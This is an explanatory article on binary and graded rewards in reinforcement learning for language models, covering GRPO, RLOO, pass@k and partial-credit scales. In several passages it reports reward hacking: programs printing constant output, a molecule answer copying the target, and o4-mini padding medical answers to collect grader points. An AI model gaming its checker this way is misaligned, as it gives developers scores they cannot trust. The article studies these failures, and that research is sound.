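# Graded and binary rewards in reinforcement learning for language models

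## How one score trains a language model

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that train a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more probable. Developers of language models usually apply it after a model has learned to write by predicting large amounts of text. The model attempts a mathematics problem or programming task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure uses the scores to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers use both binary scores, which give one value for full success and another for everything else, and graded scores, which give some credit for partial success. The effects this choice can have depend on how the training procedure turns scores into changes to the weights.

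### From prompt to score

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt (the text of the task) and the tokens so far, and the software draws one. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole response. Researchers therefore call the model a *policy* and write it π(y | x), the probability of response y to prompt x, as Han and Hu do in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026). A *rollout* is one response that the trainer samples from the policy during training.

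The *checker* is the program or model that scores a rollout, and the score is the *reward*. In training on human preferences, the checker is a second neural network trained on people's comparisons of responses. When a task has a definite right answer, the checker can be a short program. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, named this practice "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The recipe keeps the objective of preference training but replaces the neural network with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward for a correct response and 0 for any other. Half of the roughly 30,000 training prompts were mathematics problems, for which the function compared the model's final answer with the known one. The other half were instructions with checkable constraints.

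The AI company DeepSeek describes a larger application in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its model had to put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a simple rule could find it and compare it with the correct answer. For competition programming, a compiler ran the model's code against a set of tests. One version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, began this training without first learning to imitate worked solutions. Its average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

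In all these cases the checker produces one score, at the end. A test suite can check little of a half-written program, and a mathematical answer can't be checked until the model states it. In Han and Hu's formal description, every token earns a reward of zero except the last, which earns the score of the whole response. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, treat the entire response as a single action because its parts aren't scored. A developer could instead attach a process reward to each reasoning step, though DeepSeek found such steps hard to separate and judge.

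### Binary and graded scores

Suppose a programming problem comes with ten tests, and the program in one rollout passes nine. A binary reward gives it 0, the same as a program that passes none. A graded reward equal to the share of tests passed gives the first program 0.9.

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines both rewards using a program's *pass rate*, r, the number of tests it passes divided by the number of tests. The graded reward is r, which can take eleven values when there are ten tests. The binary reward is 1 if r = 1, and 0 otherwise. The two rewards differ only for programs that pass some tests but not all.

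A binary reward has two values, one for full success (the outcome the designer wants) and one for everything else. The numbers vary. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 as the typical score for a correct response and either 0 or −1 for a wrong one. A graded reward has three or more values, and the checker still awards it once, for the whole response. *Partial credit* is any score above the minimum for a response that falls short of full success.

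Most reinforcement learning for programming uses binary rewards, according to Li and colleagues, though several recent systems train on the pass rate. A reward can take more than two values even when correctness is all-or-nothing, because it may include other scores. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward, for example, was the equally weighted sum of a correctness score and a format score. The format score encouraged the model to put its reasoning between designated tags. A later stage of DeepSeek's training added a graded score, the proportion of words in the intended language.

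### The policy-gradient update

Training adjusts the policy's weights to raise its average score. For one prompt, the average is the sum, over all possible responses, of each response's score times its probability. Changing the weights changes the probabilities but not the scores. So the gradient of the average score (the direction of change in the weights that raises it fastest) is the sum of each response's score times the gradient of its probability.

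There are too many possible responses to compute that sum directly. However, the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Substituting this into the sum weights each term by the response's probability, which makes the sum an average over responses drawn from the policy. The trainer can estimate that average from a handful of rollouts. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. It requires only a score from the checker, so a compiler can serve as the checker even though it has no gradient.

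In practice a number called the *advantage* takes the place of the raw score:

update direction = average over rollouts of Aᵢ × ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here yᵢ is the i-th rollout for prompt x, Aᵢ is its advantage, and ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction to change the model's weights to make that rollout more probable. A positive advantage raises the rollout's probability, a negative one lowers it, and the update scales with the size of the advantage. *Lecture 4* of the RLHF Book's online course implements the simplest version of the rule in three lines of code.

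The advantage is the score minus a *baseline*, an estimate of the score the policy would ordinarily get. If a checker gives 10 for a failure and 11 for a success, training on raw scores strongly pushes up the probability of every sampled rollout, failures almost as much as successes. The preference for success then emerges only from the average over many samples. Subtracting a baseline near 10.5 means that each sampled success is pushed up and each sampled failure is pushed down.

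Subtracting a baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. Han and Hu give the full proof. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one whatever the weights are, so their gradients add up to zero. This means that ∇ log π averages to zero over responses drawn from the policy. Multiplying it by a baseline keeps the average at zero, as long as the baseline for a rollout doesn't depend on that rollout.

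The obvious baseline is the policy's expected score on the prompt. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which *Tulu 3* used, trains an additional network to predict this score at each token of the response. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) lists two drawbacks: the network is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token gets a score. The paper instead proposes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several rollouts for the same prompt, called a *group*, and uses their mean score as the baseline. DeepSeek sampled 64 rollouts per question in that paper and 16 for DeepSeek-R1.

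### GRPO and RLOO on a group of four

GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores. For a group of G rollouts with scores r₁ to r_G, mean μ and standard deviation σ,

GRPO: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Implementations commonly add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero. When all the scores in a group are equal, every numerator is zero, so the group gives no learning signal.

REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO, is an older estimator that Ahmadian and colleagues applied to language models. They argued that much of PPO's machinery guards against unstable updates, which are less of a danger when the policy is already a competent language model. RLOO compares each rollout with the mean of the others and does not divide:

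RLOO: Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other G − 1 scores) / (G − 1)

Take four rollouts for one prompt, three of which fail and one of which succeeds, with scores 0, 0, 0 and 1. For GRPO the mean is 0.25. The failures lie 0.25 below it and the success 0.75 above it. The squares of these distances add up to 0.75, and a quarter of that is 0.1875, whose square root is about 0.433. Each failure therefore gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58, and the success gets 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73. (This divides the sum of squares by the number of rollouts, the convention in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Dividing by one fewer, as statisticians do for a sample, would give −0.5 and 1.5.)

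RLOO subtracts the mean of the other three scores from each response's score. The other scores are all 0 for the success, so its advantage is 1 − 0 = 1. For each failure, they are 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of one third, so its advantage is about −0.33.

| Rollout | Score | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −0.58 | −0.33 |
| Second | 0 | −0.58 | −0.33 |
| Third | 0 | −0.58 | −0.33 |
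| Fourth | 1 | 1.73 | 1.00 |

Each column of advantages adds up to zero, apart from rounding, so the one success is weighted up as much as the three failures combined are weighted down. For this group, the two methods update the model in the same direction but by different amounts.

GRPO's mean includes the rollout's own score, which seems to break the condition on baselines. Han and Hu show that this does no harm as long as nothing else differs. RLOO's advantage equals the score's difference from the group mean times G / (G − 1), here 4/3, and a constant factor can be absorbed into the learning rate, which sets the overall step size. The important difference between the two methods is GRPO's division by σ, which changes how much each group counts relative to the others. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely available training library, describes a setting that turns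 this division off.

Full GRPO has two more parts. If the trainer takes several steps on the same rollouts, the policy drifts from the version that generated them, so GRPO clips the ratio between new and old probabilities to limit how much this drift can raise the training objective. The original version also penalises the policy for moving far from a reference copy of the model. Li and colleagues took one step per batch and left out the penalty, so that their GRPO and RLOO runs differed only in the advantage. Hugging Face's default settings also use one step per batch and no penalty. With or without these parts, the checker's score affects the weights only through Aᵢ.

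### One advantage for every token

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. The advantage Aᵢ therefore multiplies every token's term equally. *DeepSeekMath* gives every token in a response the same advantage when only the final answer gets a score, and Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) derive this as a theorem in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*.

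Suppose the successful rollout in the group of four is 2,000 tokens long. Every token in it has an advantage of 1.73, whether it belongs to the step that solved the problem, a false start that the model later abandoned, or the opening pleasantries. Every token in the failed rollouts has an advantage of −0.58, including any correct reasoning before the mistake. The method can rank rollouts against each other but cannot rank the tokens within one. *FIPO* (2026) points out that PPO differs because its additional network supplies a separate estimate at each token.

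The original GRPO formula divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so a token in a short response moves the weights more than a token in a long response with the same advantage. Hugging Face omits this division from its version, citing research that found that it biased training with respect to length. The trainer processes graded and binary scores in the same way. If the checker returns 0.9, the trainer turns it into a single advantage and applies that to the whole program, including the faulty line.

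### Counting successes with pass@k

Researchers comparing trained models need a measure that does not depend on the reward used in training. In programming, the usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test. A program that passes nine of ten tests counts as a failure, even if the model's training reward would have given it 0.9. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) chose not to use a graded measure in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model. They knew that an earlier benchmark had reported the share of tests passed alongside the share of problems solved, to get steadier numbers when models solved hardly any problems outright.

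Drawing k programs once and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n for each problem (200 in their case), counted the c programs that passed everything, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that a random selection of k programs contains no success. With four programs, one of them correct, and k = 2, there are six possible pairs, three of which miss the correct program, so pass@2 is 0.5. The tempting shortcut is to take the success rate of one in four and compute 1 − 0.75², which gives about 0.44. On average the shortcut comes out too low. The researchers then average the result over all problems in the benchmark.

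A model's pass@k score depends heavily on k. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Pass@1 reflects how reliably a model succeeds, while pass@k at large k reflects how many problems it can solve given enough tries. Training can improve one while worsening the other. When Plyusov and colleagues trained with GRPO on groups of eight rollouts instead of two, pass@1 improved and pass@256 got worse.

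## What the levels of a graded score stand for

Unlike pass@k, which counts only full successes, a graded reward also distinguishes between failures. Developers use its levels to represent at least five things: how far a program got before it failed, how many checks a response passed, how closely it matches a known answer, how highly a judge rates it, or what kind of response it is. The usual argument for partial credit assumes that a higher-scoring failure needs fewer repairs to become a full success, which is true of only some of these scales.

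### Stages reached

An early scale for language models came from researchers at Salesforce. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, scored each program by the point at which it failed, with four possible outcomes. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, use more stages and add credit for each test passed. (They combine this score with a separate one for security.)

| Outcome | Le and colleagues | Sijwali and Saha |
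|---|---|---|
| Does not compile or parse | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Crashes | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Runs but prints nothing | −0.3 | 0.4 |
| Prints output but passes no test | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Passes some tests | −0.3 | 0.6 + 0.4 × pass rate |
| Passes every test | 1.0 | 1.0 |

On the 2022 scale, a program that fails one of ten tests gets the same −0.3 as one that fails all ten. *MA-RLHF* (2024) instead scores a program that compiles and runs as −0.3 + 1.3 × pass rate, so a program that passes nine of ten tests gets a score of 0.87.

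The extra stages in the 2026 scale came from looking at how programs fail. In Sijwali and Saha's benchmark runs, roughly 60% of failures produced wrong output and 25% produced none. One frequent pattern was a program that read a number, doubled it and never printed the result. Adding one print statement would fix this program, but a binary reward gives it the same score as a program with a syntax error, while the staged score gives it 0.4.

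A middle score on these scales shows how far a program got through the checker's stages. A successful program has to pass every stage, so a program that fails at one needs at least one repair there. But the score doesn't show how many more repairs it will need after that. On the 2026 scale, a program that is correct except for one missing bracket gets 0.0, while a program that only prints "hello" gets 0.6.

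The reward in *CodeRL* is still a graded final score, not a process reward, because its stages are steps in the checking, which starts after the model has finished writing. *CodeRL* also estimated scores for individual tokens, using the internal states of a second network that learned to predict which of the four outcomes a program would have.

### Share of checks passed

A pass rate counts passed checks, and developers can count satisfied requirements in the same way when there is no code to run. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) have one language model turn each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no criteria, and a model then judges the response against each one. In their example, the response must mention Paris, avoid the word "travel" and contain exactly three bullet points. A response that meets two of these requirements earns 2/3. Its strict score, which is 1 only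 if every requirement is met, is 0. Dash and colleagues call the difference between the two scores, here 2/3, the relaxation gap. It measures how much credit the graded reward gives an incomplete response.

When the requirements are separate, as in this example, the count gives a fair idea of how much needs repair, because each unmet item usually requires one change. Tests of a program are less separate, since one bug can make many of them fail, and a test may pass only after the programmer has fixed several bugs. *Social Diversity for ATL Repair* (2022), a paper on automated program repair, describes the resulting plateaus, where correcting part of a defect leaves the number of passed tests unchanged. Two programs may also pass the same number of tests but not the same ones, so *Semantic Evolution over Populations for LLM-Guided Automated Program Repair* (2026) records which tests each candidate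 passes as well as how many.

Li and colleagues checked whether programs that passed more tests needed fewer repairs. They took 392 programming tasks on which no rollout in the group had fully succeeded, and had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with a correct one. The model labelled some failures as close enough to patch and others as wrong in approach, for instance because they used a different core algorithm or ran too slowly. In 116 of the 318 tasks that had both kinds of failure, or 36.5%, the best-scoring program with a wrong approach passed more tests than the best-scoring patchable one.

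One task asks for a grid in which each cell holds the product of all the other cells, modulo 12345. A brute-force program multiplied the whole grid together and divided by each cell in turn. It passed 84% of the tests before the enormous numbers made it time out, so it outscored a program that was closer to the right method but had a logical error. A model assigned the labels, so the 36.5% is approximate, but the pass rate doesn't measure how many repairs a program still needs.

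### Closeness to a reference answer

Question-answering systems often compare the model's answer with a reference. The binary version is exact match, which gives 1 if the words are identical and 0 otherwise. The common graded version is token-F1, which Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, use as a training reward. It combines two fractions. Precision, P, is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference. Recall, R, is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. Token-F1 is their harmonic mean:

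F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the reference is "Marie Skłodowska Curie" and the model answers "Marie Curie". Both words of the answer are in the reference, so precision is 1. The answer has two of the reference's three words, so recall is 2/3, and F1 is 0.8. If the model answers "Pierre Curie", precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3, and F1 is 0.4. Exact match gives both answers 0. If a question has several acceptable answers, the score is the highest F1 against any of them.

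A middle score measures how much wording an answer shares with the reference. "Marie Curie" and "Pierre Curie" can both get a middle score, though a reader would accept "Marie Curie" as correct. "Pierre Curie" is only one word away from a correct answer, but the model may have reached it by searching for the wrong person, and would then need to search again. A correct answer can also score zero, as "twelve" does when the reference is "12".

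The same idea works for code. *SWE-RL* (2025) scores a bug fix from 0 to 1 by its textual similarity to the fix that the software's developers adopted. A binary reward for exact matches still averaged about zero at the end of training because such matches are so rare. However, programmers can often fix the same bug in several ways, so a fix that looks different from the developers' may still work. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that similarity scores below 0.5 tended to be an unreliable guide for training.

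*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example from chemistry. The task was to propose the starting chemicals for making a given molecule, and the checker measured how similar the proposed chemicals were to the true ones. Because a molecule shares most of its structure with its starting chemicals, submitting the target molecule itself as the answer scored 0.67, while honest wrong answers averaged between 0.37 and 0.59.

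### A judge's grade

Summaries and open-ended advice may have no tests and no single right answer, so developers ask another language model to grade them. *ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) trains on whole-number grades from 1 to 10. A 6 on this scale is a judgment about quality. It is hard to say how many repairs would raise a response from 6 to 10, because advice has no definite point at which it is finished.

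A judge's grades also vary when it grades the same response more than once. Patel and colleagues took 1,000 prompts with eight responses each and had the same judge grade every response 16 times. Each round of grading ranked the eight responses to a prompt, and they measured how well the 16 rankings agreed on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). The median was 0.614. They conjecture that stable training needs at least 0.9.

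A designer can write grading instructions that define each grade by how serious the errors are. For mathematical proofs, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) defines four grades: "incorrect", "partial" for significant errors or omissions, "almost" for minor ones, and "correct". A higher grade then means that less is wrong with the proof, as long as the judge can tell a minor error from a significant one.

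### A level for another kind of behaviour

Some levels of a graded score mark a response as different in kind. One reward that Jayadas and colleagues test equals token-F1 whenever token-F1 is above zero. If the answer shares no word with the reference, the reward is 0.1 for a response in the required format and 0 for any other. The 0.1 is credit for format alone, and it can rank responses in the wrong order. A 40-word answer that contains the one-word reference has an F1 of about 0.05, so it scores less than a correctly formatted response that is entirely wrong.

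The levels of a graded score can express what the designer prefers rather than how much repair a response needs. Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Let Execution Do the Teaching*, give 1 to a C++ program that passes verification, but 0.975 if the response around it has a formatting error that their software can recover from, even though the program itself may need no repair. A designer who gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer prefers that the model decline than answer wrongly. Yet the wrong answer might be one digit away from the right one, while the model that declined may have no solution to repair.

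### Order and distance

A graded scale orders the levels and sets distances between them. The ordering assumes less than the distances do. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) calculates how much of the ordering a binary reward loses. If two responses differ in quality, a binary reward can rank them only when one of them is a full success. With four equally common levels of quality, a binary reward ranks half of such pairs, while a graded reward that follows true quality ranks them all. The pass-rate reversals that Li and colleagues found show that real scores may not follow true quality.

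The distances between levels matter because an algorithm such as GRPO compares each score with the group's mean. Suppose a group has four programs: one doesn't parse, one crashes, one prints wrong output on every test and one passes everything. The 2022 scale gives −1.0, −0.6, −0.3 and 1.0, with a mean of −0.225. The 2026 scale gives 0.0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, with a mean of 0.45. Both scales rank the programs in the same order, but the program with wrong output is below the mean on the 2022 scale and above it on the 2026 scale. GRPO would therefore make that program less probable with the 2022 scale and more probable with the 2026 scale.

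Designers often choose the distances between levels by hand. For example, *RefineRL* (2026) compares two rewards, the fraction of tests passed before the first failure and the square of that fraction. Squaring keeps the scores in the same order but lowers 0.5 to 0.25.

*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) discards the distances between scores. It ranks the responses in a group and spaces their advantages evenly from 2 for the best to −2 for the worst. The four programs above would get 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2 under any scale that ranked them in the same order. Choi and colleagues designed the method for reward models that learn from people's choices between two responses. Those choices show which response people prefer, but give much less information about how strongly they prefer it. Ranking would not correct a scale that puts responses in the wrong order.

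### A program that prints constant answers

Suppose a problem asks for "yes" or "no", and the right answer is "no" in six of its ten tests. A program that ignores its input and prints "no" has a pass rate of 0.6. It gets 0.84 on Sijwali and Saha's scale, where a program that is correct except for a missing print statement gets 0.4. Le and colleagues' scale gives both programs −0.3. A judge who read the code could see at once that the first program has to be written from scratch and the second needs only one repair, but none of the three scores reflects this difference.

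Zarov and colleagues found this problem repeatedly when they audited their training tasks. In one task, the model had to build a graphics driver, and 93% of the visible tests of its compiler expected compilation to fail. The top three scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.76, with about 80% of each coming from always reporting that compilation had failed, while the best honest driver scored 0.37.

One remedy is to correct the score for chance. Youden's J does this by adding the shares of "yes" and "no" cases that the program gets right, then subtracting 1. A program that always prints "no" gets 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and a perfect program gets 1. This fixes the bottom of the scale, but a middle score still measures how often the program is right, not how much work remains.

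Models trained on graded rewards vary in how often they write degenerate programs, such as ones that always print the same output. *X-Coder* (2026) used the share of tests passed as the reward and found constant or otherwise degenerate output in only four of the 700 responses it inspected. In *Agnostics* (2025), models earned 0.2 for any program that ran cleanly but gave wrong output, and they learned to submit programs that only printed a fixed string such as "0".

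### A proof with one unjustified step

An otherwise sound proof can reach a true conclusion but leave one step unjustified. It scores 1 if the checker reads only the final answer, and 0.9 on a checklist of ten equally weighted steps. The 0.9 is the same whether the missing justification is a line of routine algebra or the central difficulty of the problem.

Grading instructions for proofs are meant to separate these cases. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's system for the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. The system's judge gives 0.5 to a proof that is generally correct with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to one with severe omissions. The instructions in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) use 7, 6, 1 and 0 points. A proof with a small gap in logic can still earn 6, but one with an unjustified claim can earn at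 most 1.

The proof with the routine gap therefore gets half of full marks on the first scale and six sevenths on the second. If the missing step is the central one, the proof gets 0 on the first scale and 1 or 0 on the second. Both scales rank the two proofs by how much repair they need, but only if the judge recognises which step is central. Models can fail to recognise it. At the 2026 Olympiad, Moshkov and colleagues' internal judges and a separate jury of models both estimated the system's total at about 32 points out of 42, and the official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from two problems on which the models gave more credit to proofs that the official graders thought worth one point out of seven.

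## The credit-assignment argument, premise by premise

Developers who recommend partial credit usually give one reason: a binary score treats a near miss like a hopeless attempt, so the model can't learn from what it got right. OpenAI gave this advice to customers who trained its models on their own tasks, a service it calls reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Graders*, the guide to writing checkers for the service, recommends "a smooth score, not a pass/fail stamp", because a score that rises gradually helps the training procedure pick out the changes that matter. Microsoft also suggests partial credit in its documentation for this kind of training. (OpenAI is winding the service down. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used it lost access on 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers can't start new training jobs from 6 January 2027.)

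halo-forge's *Graduated Rewards*, the documentation of a toolkit for training programming models, makes the same case: with a binary reward, the model can't tell "terrible" from "almost there". Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, call this a severe credit-assignment problem, because one wrong final answer wipes out all the progress before it.

Written out in full, the argument has five statements:

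1. A binary score gives near misses and hopeless attempts the same value.
2. The training procedure learns only from differences between scores.
3. A binary score therefore loses the evidence about what a failed response got right.
4. Partial success lies on the way to full success.
5. Rewarding partial success therefore makes full success more frequent.

### Failures differ in quality

Statement 1 is true by definition, but it matters only if failures differ in quality, as they do in mathematics. Liu and colleagues examined 3,000 wrong solutions from training and found that 88% contained at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the steps.

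A correct opening may still be of little use, for example if it only restates the problem. Liu and colleagues tested this on the 30 questions of the 2025 AIME. They sampled 32 solutions to each question, cut each wrong one off just before its first error, and had the model continue 32 times from each cut. On eight questions, all 32 solutions had failed but at least one continuation succeeded. However, a question with 32 failures could get up to 1,024 continuations, and the model might have solved some of the eight questions with 1,024 fresh attempts too.

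### Only differences count

Statement 2 follows because subtracting a baseline leaves no signal when a group's scores are all equal. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* warns that a model that never answers correctly can't improve. That is true of a binary reward, but a graded reward can score one failure higher than another, so the model can learn something before its first success.

However, the training procedure has to preserve those differences. halo-forge scores programs on nine levels, from 0.0 for a syntax error to 1.0 for correct output, then trains only on those that reach a threshold. The recommended threshold is 0.5, the score for compiling without warnings, so a program that compiles and then crashes is kept along with a correct one. The filter either keeps or discards each program, but the nine levels let the developer adjust the threshold, for instance raising it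 from 0.3 to 0.7 as the model improves.

### A task with two parts

Statement 3 is too strong. Even with a binary reward, responses that get one part right succeed more often than responses that don't, so the reward provides some evidence about that part. On a hard task this evidence is rare, and a simple calculation shows how rare it is.

Suppose a task needs two independent parts, A and B, which the policy gets right with probabilities p_A and p_B. Training can change p_A by adjusting A's logit, θ_A, where p_A = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ_A)). As θ_A increases, p_A rises at a rate of p_A(1 − p_A).

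With a binary reward, the average score is the probability of getting both parts right, p_A × p_B. With half credit for each part, it is (p_A + p_B) / 2. Differentiating each with respect to θ_A gives the gradient on A's logit:

Binary reward: p_A(1 − p_A) × p_B

Half credit for each part: p_A(1 − p_A) × 1/2

Half credit multiplies the gradient on A by 1 / (2p_B), where p_B is the probability that the policy gets B right. If p_B is 1%, the gradient is 50 times larger.

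Counting rollouts gives the same answer. Suppose p_A is 0.5 and the trainer samples 200 rollouts. About 100 of them get A right, and about one of those also gets B right. The binary reward rewards A only in that one rollout, with a full point. With half credit, A earns half a point in each of the 100 rollouts, for a total of 50.

The gap widens with more parts. If a task has n parts, each completed with probability p, the binary gradient on one part is p(1 − p) × pⁿ⁻¹, while equal credit for each part gives p(1 − p) / n. With five parts and p = 0.2, the graded gradient is 125 times larger. Full success happens only about once in 3,125 rollouts, so most binary rewards would be zero.

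This is the strongest form of the case for partial credit, and it applies to hard tasks. The two gradients are equal at p_B = 0.5. Above that, the binary gradient is larger, and it is twice as large when B always succeeds. GRPO also narrows the gap, because dividing by the standard deviation scales up rare successes. With p_A = 0.5, p_B = 0.01 and a very large group, the factor of 50 falls to about 14.

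The calculation also assumes that the parts are independent, that full success requires both, and that the checker can score each separately. Some real tasks nearly meet these assumptions. In one example from OpenAI's guide, a model extracts a person's name and email address from a text. Its score is the average of the scores for the two fields, with some tolerance for misspelling the name.

### Noise from the other part

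Partial credit for B interferes with learning A. The checker adds both half points into one score, and the trainer uses that score to update both A and B. A rollout that gets A wrong and B right can therefore score above the baseline, and the update makes the wrong version of A more likely.

To measure this, let a be 1 if a rollout gets A right and 0 if not, and define b the same way for B. If the baseline is the policy's expected score, one rollout's estimate of the gradient on A's logit is (score − baseline) × (a − p_A). B contributes (b − p_B)(a − p_A) / 2 to this estimate. Because the parts are independent, this contribution averages to zero over many rollouts, but it is nonzero in each one.

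With n equally difficult parts, the noise from the other parts has a standard deviation √(n − 1) times as large as the gradient. That is twice the gradient for five parts and ten times the gradient for 101. Averaging over about n − 1 rollouts brings the noise down to the size of the gradient. A separate score for each part, applied only to that part, would remove this noise.

None of this favours a binary reward on hard tasks, because B's outcome disturbs the binary estimate even more. When p_A is 0.5, half credit gives a better ratio of gradient to noise than a binary reward as long as p_B is below about 0.71. At p_B = 0.01, the ratio is about 71 times better with half credit.

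### Counting bits

Some writers make the same case with information theory. The information in a score is at most its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. For a binary score with success rate p, the entropy in bits is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A binary score carries 1 bit when the success rate is 50% and about 0.08 bits when it is 1%. A score with three levels carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, when all three are equally common. If full success stays at 1% and the two lower levels share the rest equally, the three-level score carries about 1.07 bits, about 13 times as much as the binary score.

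These numbers are tiny compared with the length of a response. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites a software-engineering set-up in which a model used about 131,000 tokens per attempt. At a 1% success rate, a binary score in that set-up would carry about 0.6 bits per million tokens. For comparison, Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of capacity in its weights per token of training data.

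However, a score that carries more bits isn't necessarily more useful, because entropy measures how much the score varies, whatever the cause. For example, a checker could toss a coin for every failed response and award either 0 or 0.5. With a 1% success rate, its scores would also carry 1.07 bits, but the extra bit would have nothing to do with the quality of the response and would only add noise to the update.

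Counting bits has also led to a wrong prediction about training methods. A developer can repeatedly train a model to imitate its own successful responses, which supplies a target at every token instead of one score at the end. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that, judged by bits per token, this method should easily beat policy gradients. In practice it works less well. This example compares training methods, not rewards, but it is a reason to distrust bit counts as a guide to how much a model will learn.

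### From partial success to full success

Statement 4 must hold in the two-part task because every full success includes a correct A. With many graded scores, it may not hold. The brute-force grid program that Li and colleagues found had a high pass rate but used the wrong method. Making such programs more likely may not bring the model closer to a correct solution.

Statement 5 can fail even when partial success does lead to full success. Partial credit may change which policy earns the highest average score, or the model may find an easier way to earn the credit. The second problem occurred in a worked example in OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025). The company trained o4-mini, a small reasoning model, on 100 medical questions. The model had to answer each with a single phrase, such as a diagnosis.

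The first reward was 85% text similarity and 15% exact match. It gave "hypopituitarism" 0.48 when the right answer was "pituitary adenoma", a different condition. It gave "gallstone ileus" only 0.82 because the reference spelled it "gall stone ileus". The score was finely graded, but the model's average reward stagnated during training.

OpenAI then had a second model grade the answers on a points system. An answer could earn 0.35 for being a clinical synonym, 0.35 for naming a disease in the same family, and 0.15 each for overlapping words and an exact match. Scores rose, sometimes by 20 to 30 percentage points, but the answers didn't become more accurate. The model being trained was writing synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans instead of one phrase, which gave it more ways to earn points.

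A third version set stricter rules about the answer's form and reduced the weight of wording to 10%. After training with it, the model averaged about 0.72 on 100 test questions, compared with 0.67 for the original model. These scores are graded, so the averages don't show how many more answers were fully correct.

### Grading outcomes and locating credit

The main objection to the argument is that it is misnamed. Credit assignment means working out which parts of a behaviour caused its outcome, and a graded reward doesn't do that. A score of 0.5 indicates that a response was half right, but doesn't identify the parts that were right. Mishra and colleagues proved that GRPO still gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so grading changes only how much weight each rollout gets.

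Suppose one rollout in a group of four gets A right and B wrong, and the other three get both wrong. Binary scores would all be 0, so the group would provide no learning signal. With half credit, the scores are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.125, so the best rollout is 0.375 above the mean. The update makes both its correct A and its mistake in B more probable. Only comparison with other rollouts can separate the two. Over many groups, mistakes in B occur both in rollouts with A right and in rollouts with A wrong, so the updates to their probability tend to cancel, while a correct A keeps appearing in the better-scoring rollouts.

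Comparing attempts assigns credit less precisely as tasks get longer. The software-engineering attempts that Zhang cites averaged about 64 turns, each with its own action. If the model makes one bad tool call on the third turn and fails, GRPO penalises dozens of sensible later actions as much as the bad call.

Other methods assign credit to separate parts of a response. One version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* uses a process reward model, a network that scores each reasoning step. The trainer normalises these scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the scores for its own step and all later ones. If a response has three steps with normalised scores of 1, 0.5 and −1.5, their tokens get advantages of 0, −1 and −1.5. The final step gets the largest penalty, but its low score also leaves the first step with no credit and the second with a penalty.

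This precision depends on the process reward model being right. According to *VeriGate* (2026), a process reward model gives feedback on individual steps, which a reliable checker of final answers does not, but the model can be biased and exploited.

### A share of correct steps on GSM8K

Rewards described as "process rewards" don't always assign credit to individual steps. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Their binary reward checked the final answer. Their process reward was the share of the model's intermediate calculations that matched a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. GRPO received this reward as one number for the whole response, so it was graded but did not assign credit to individual steps.

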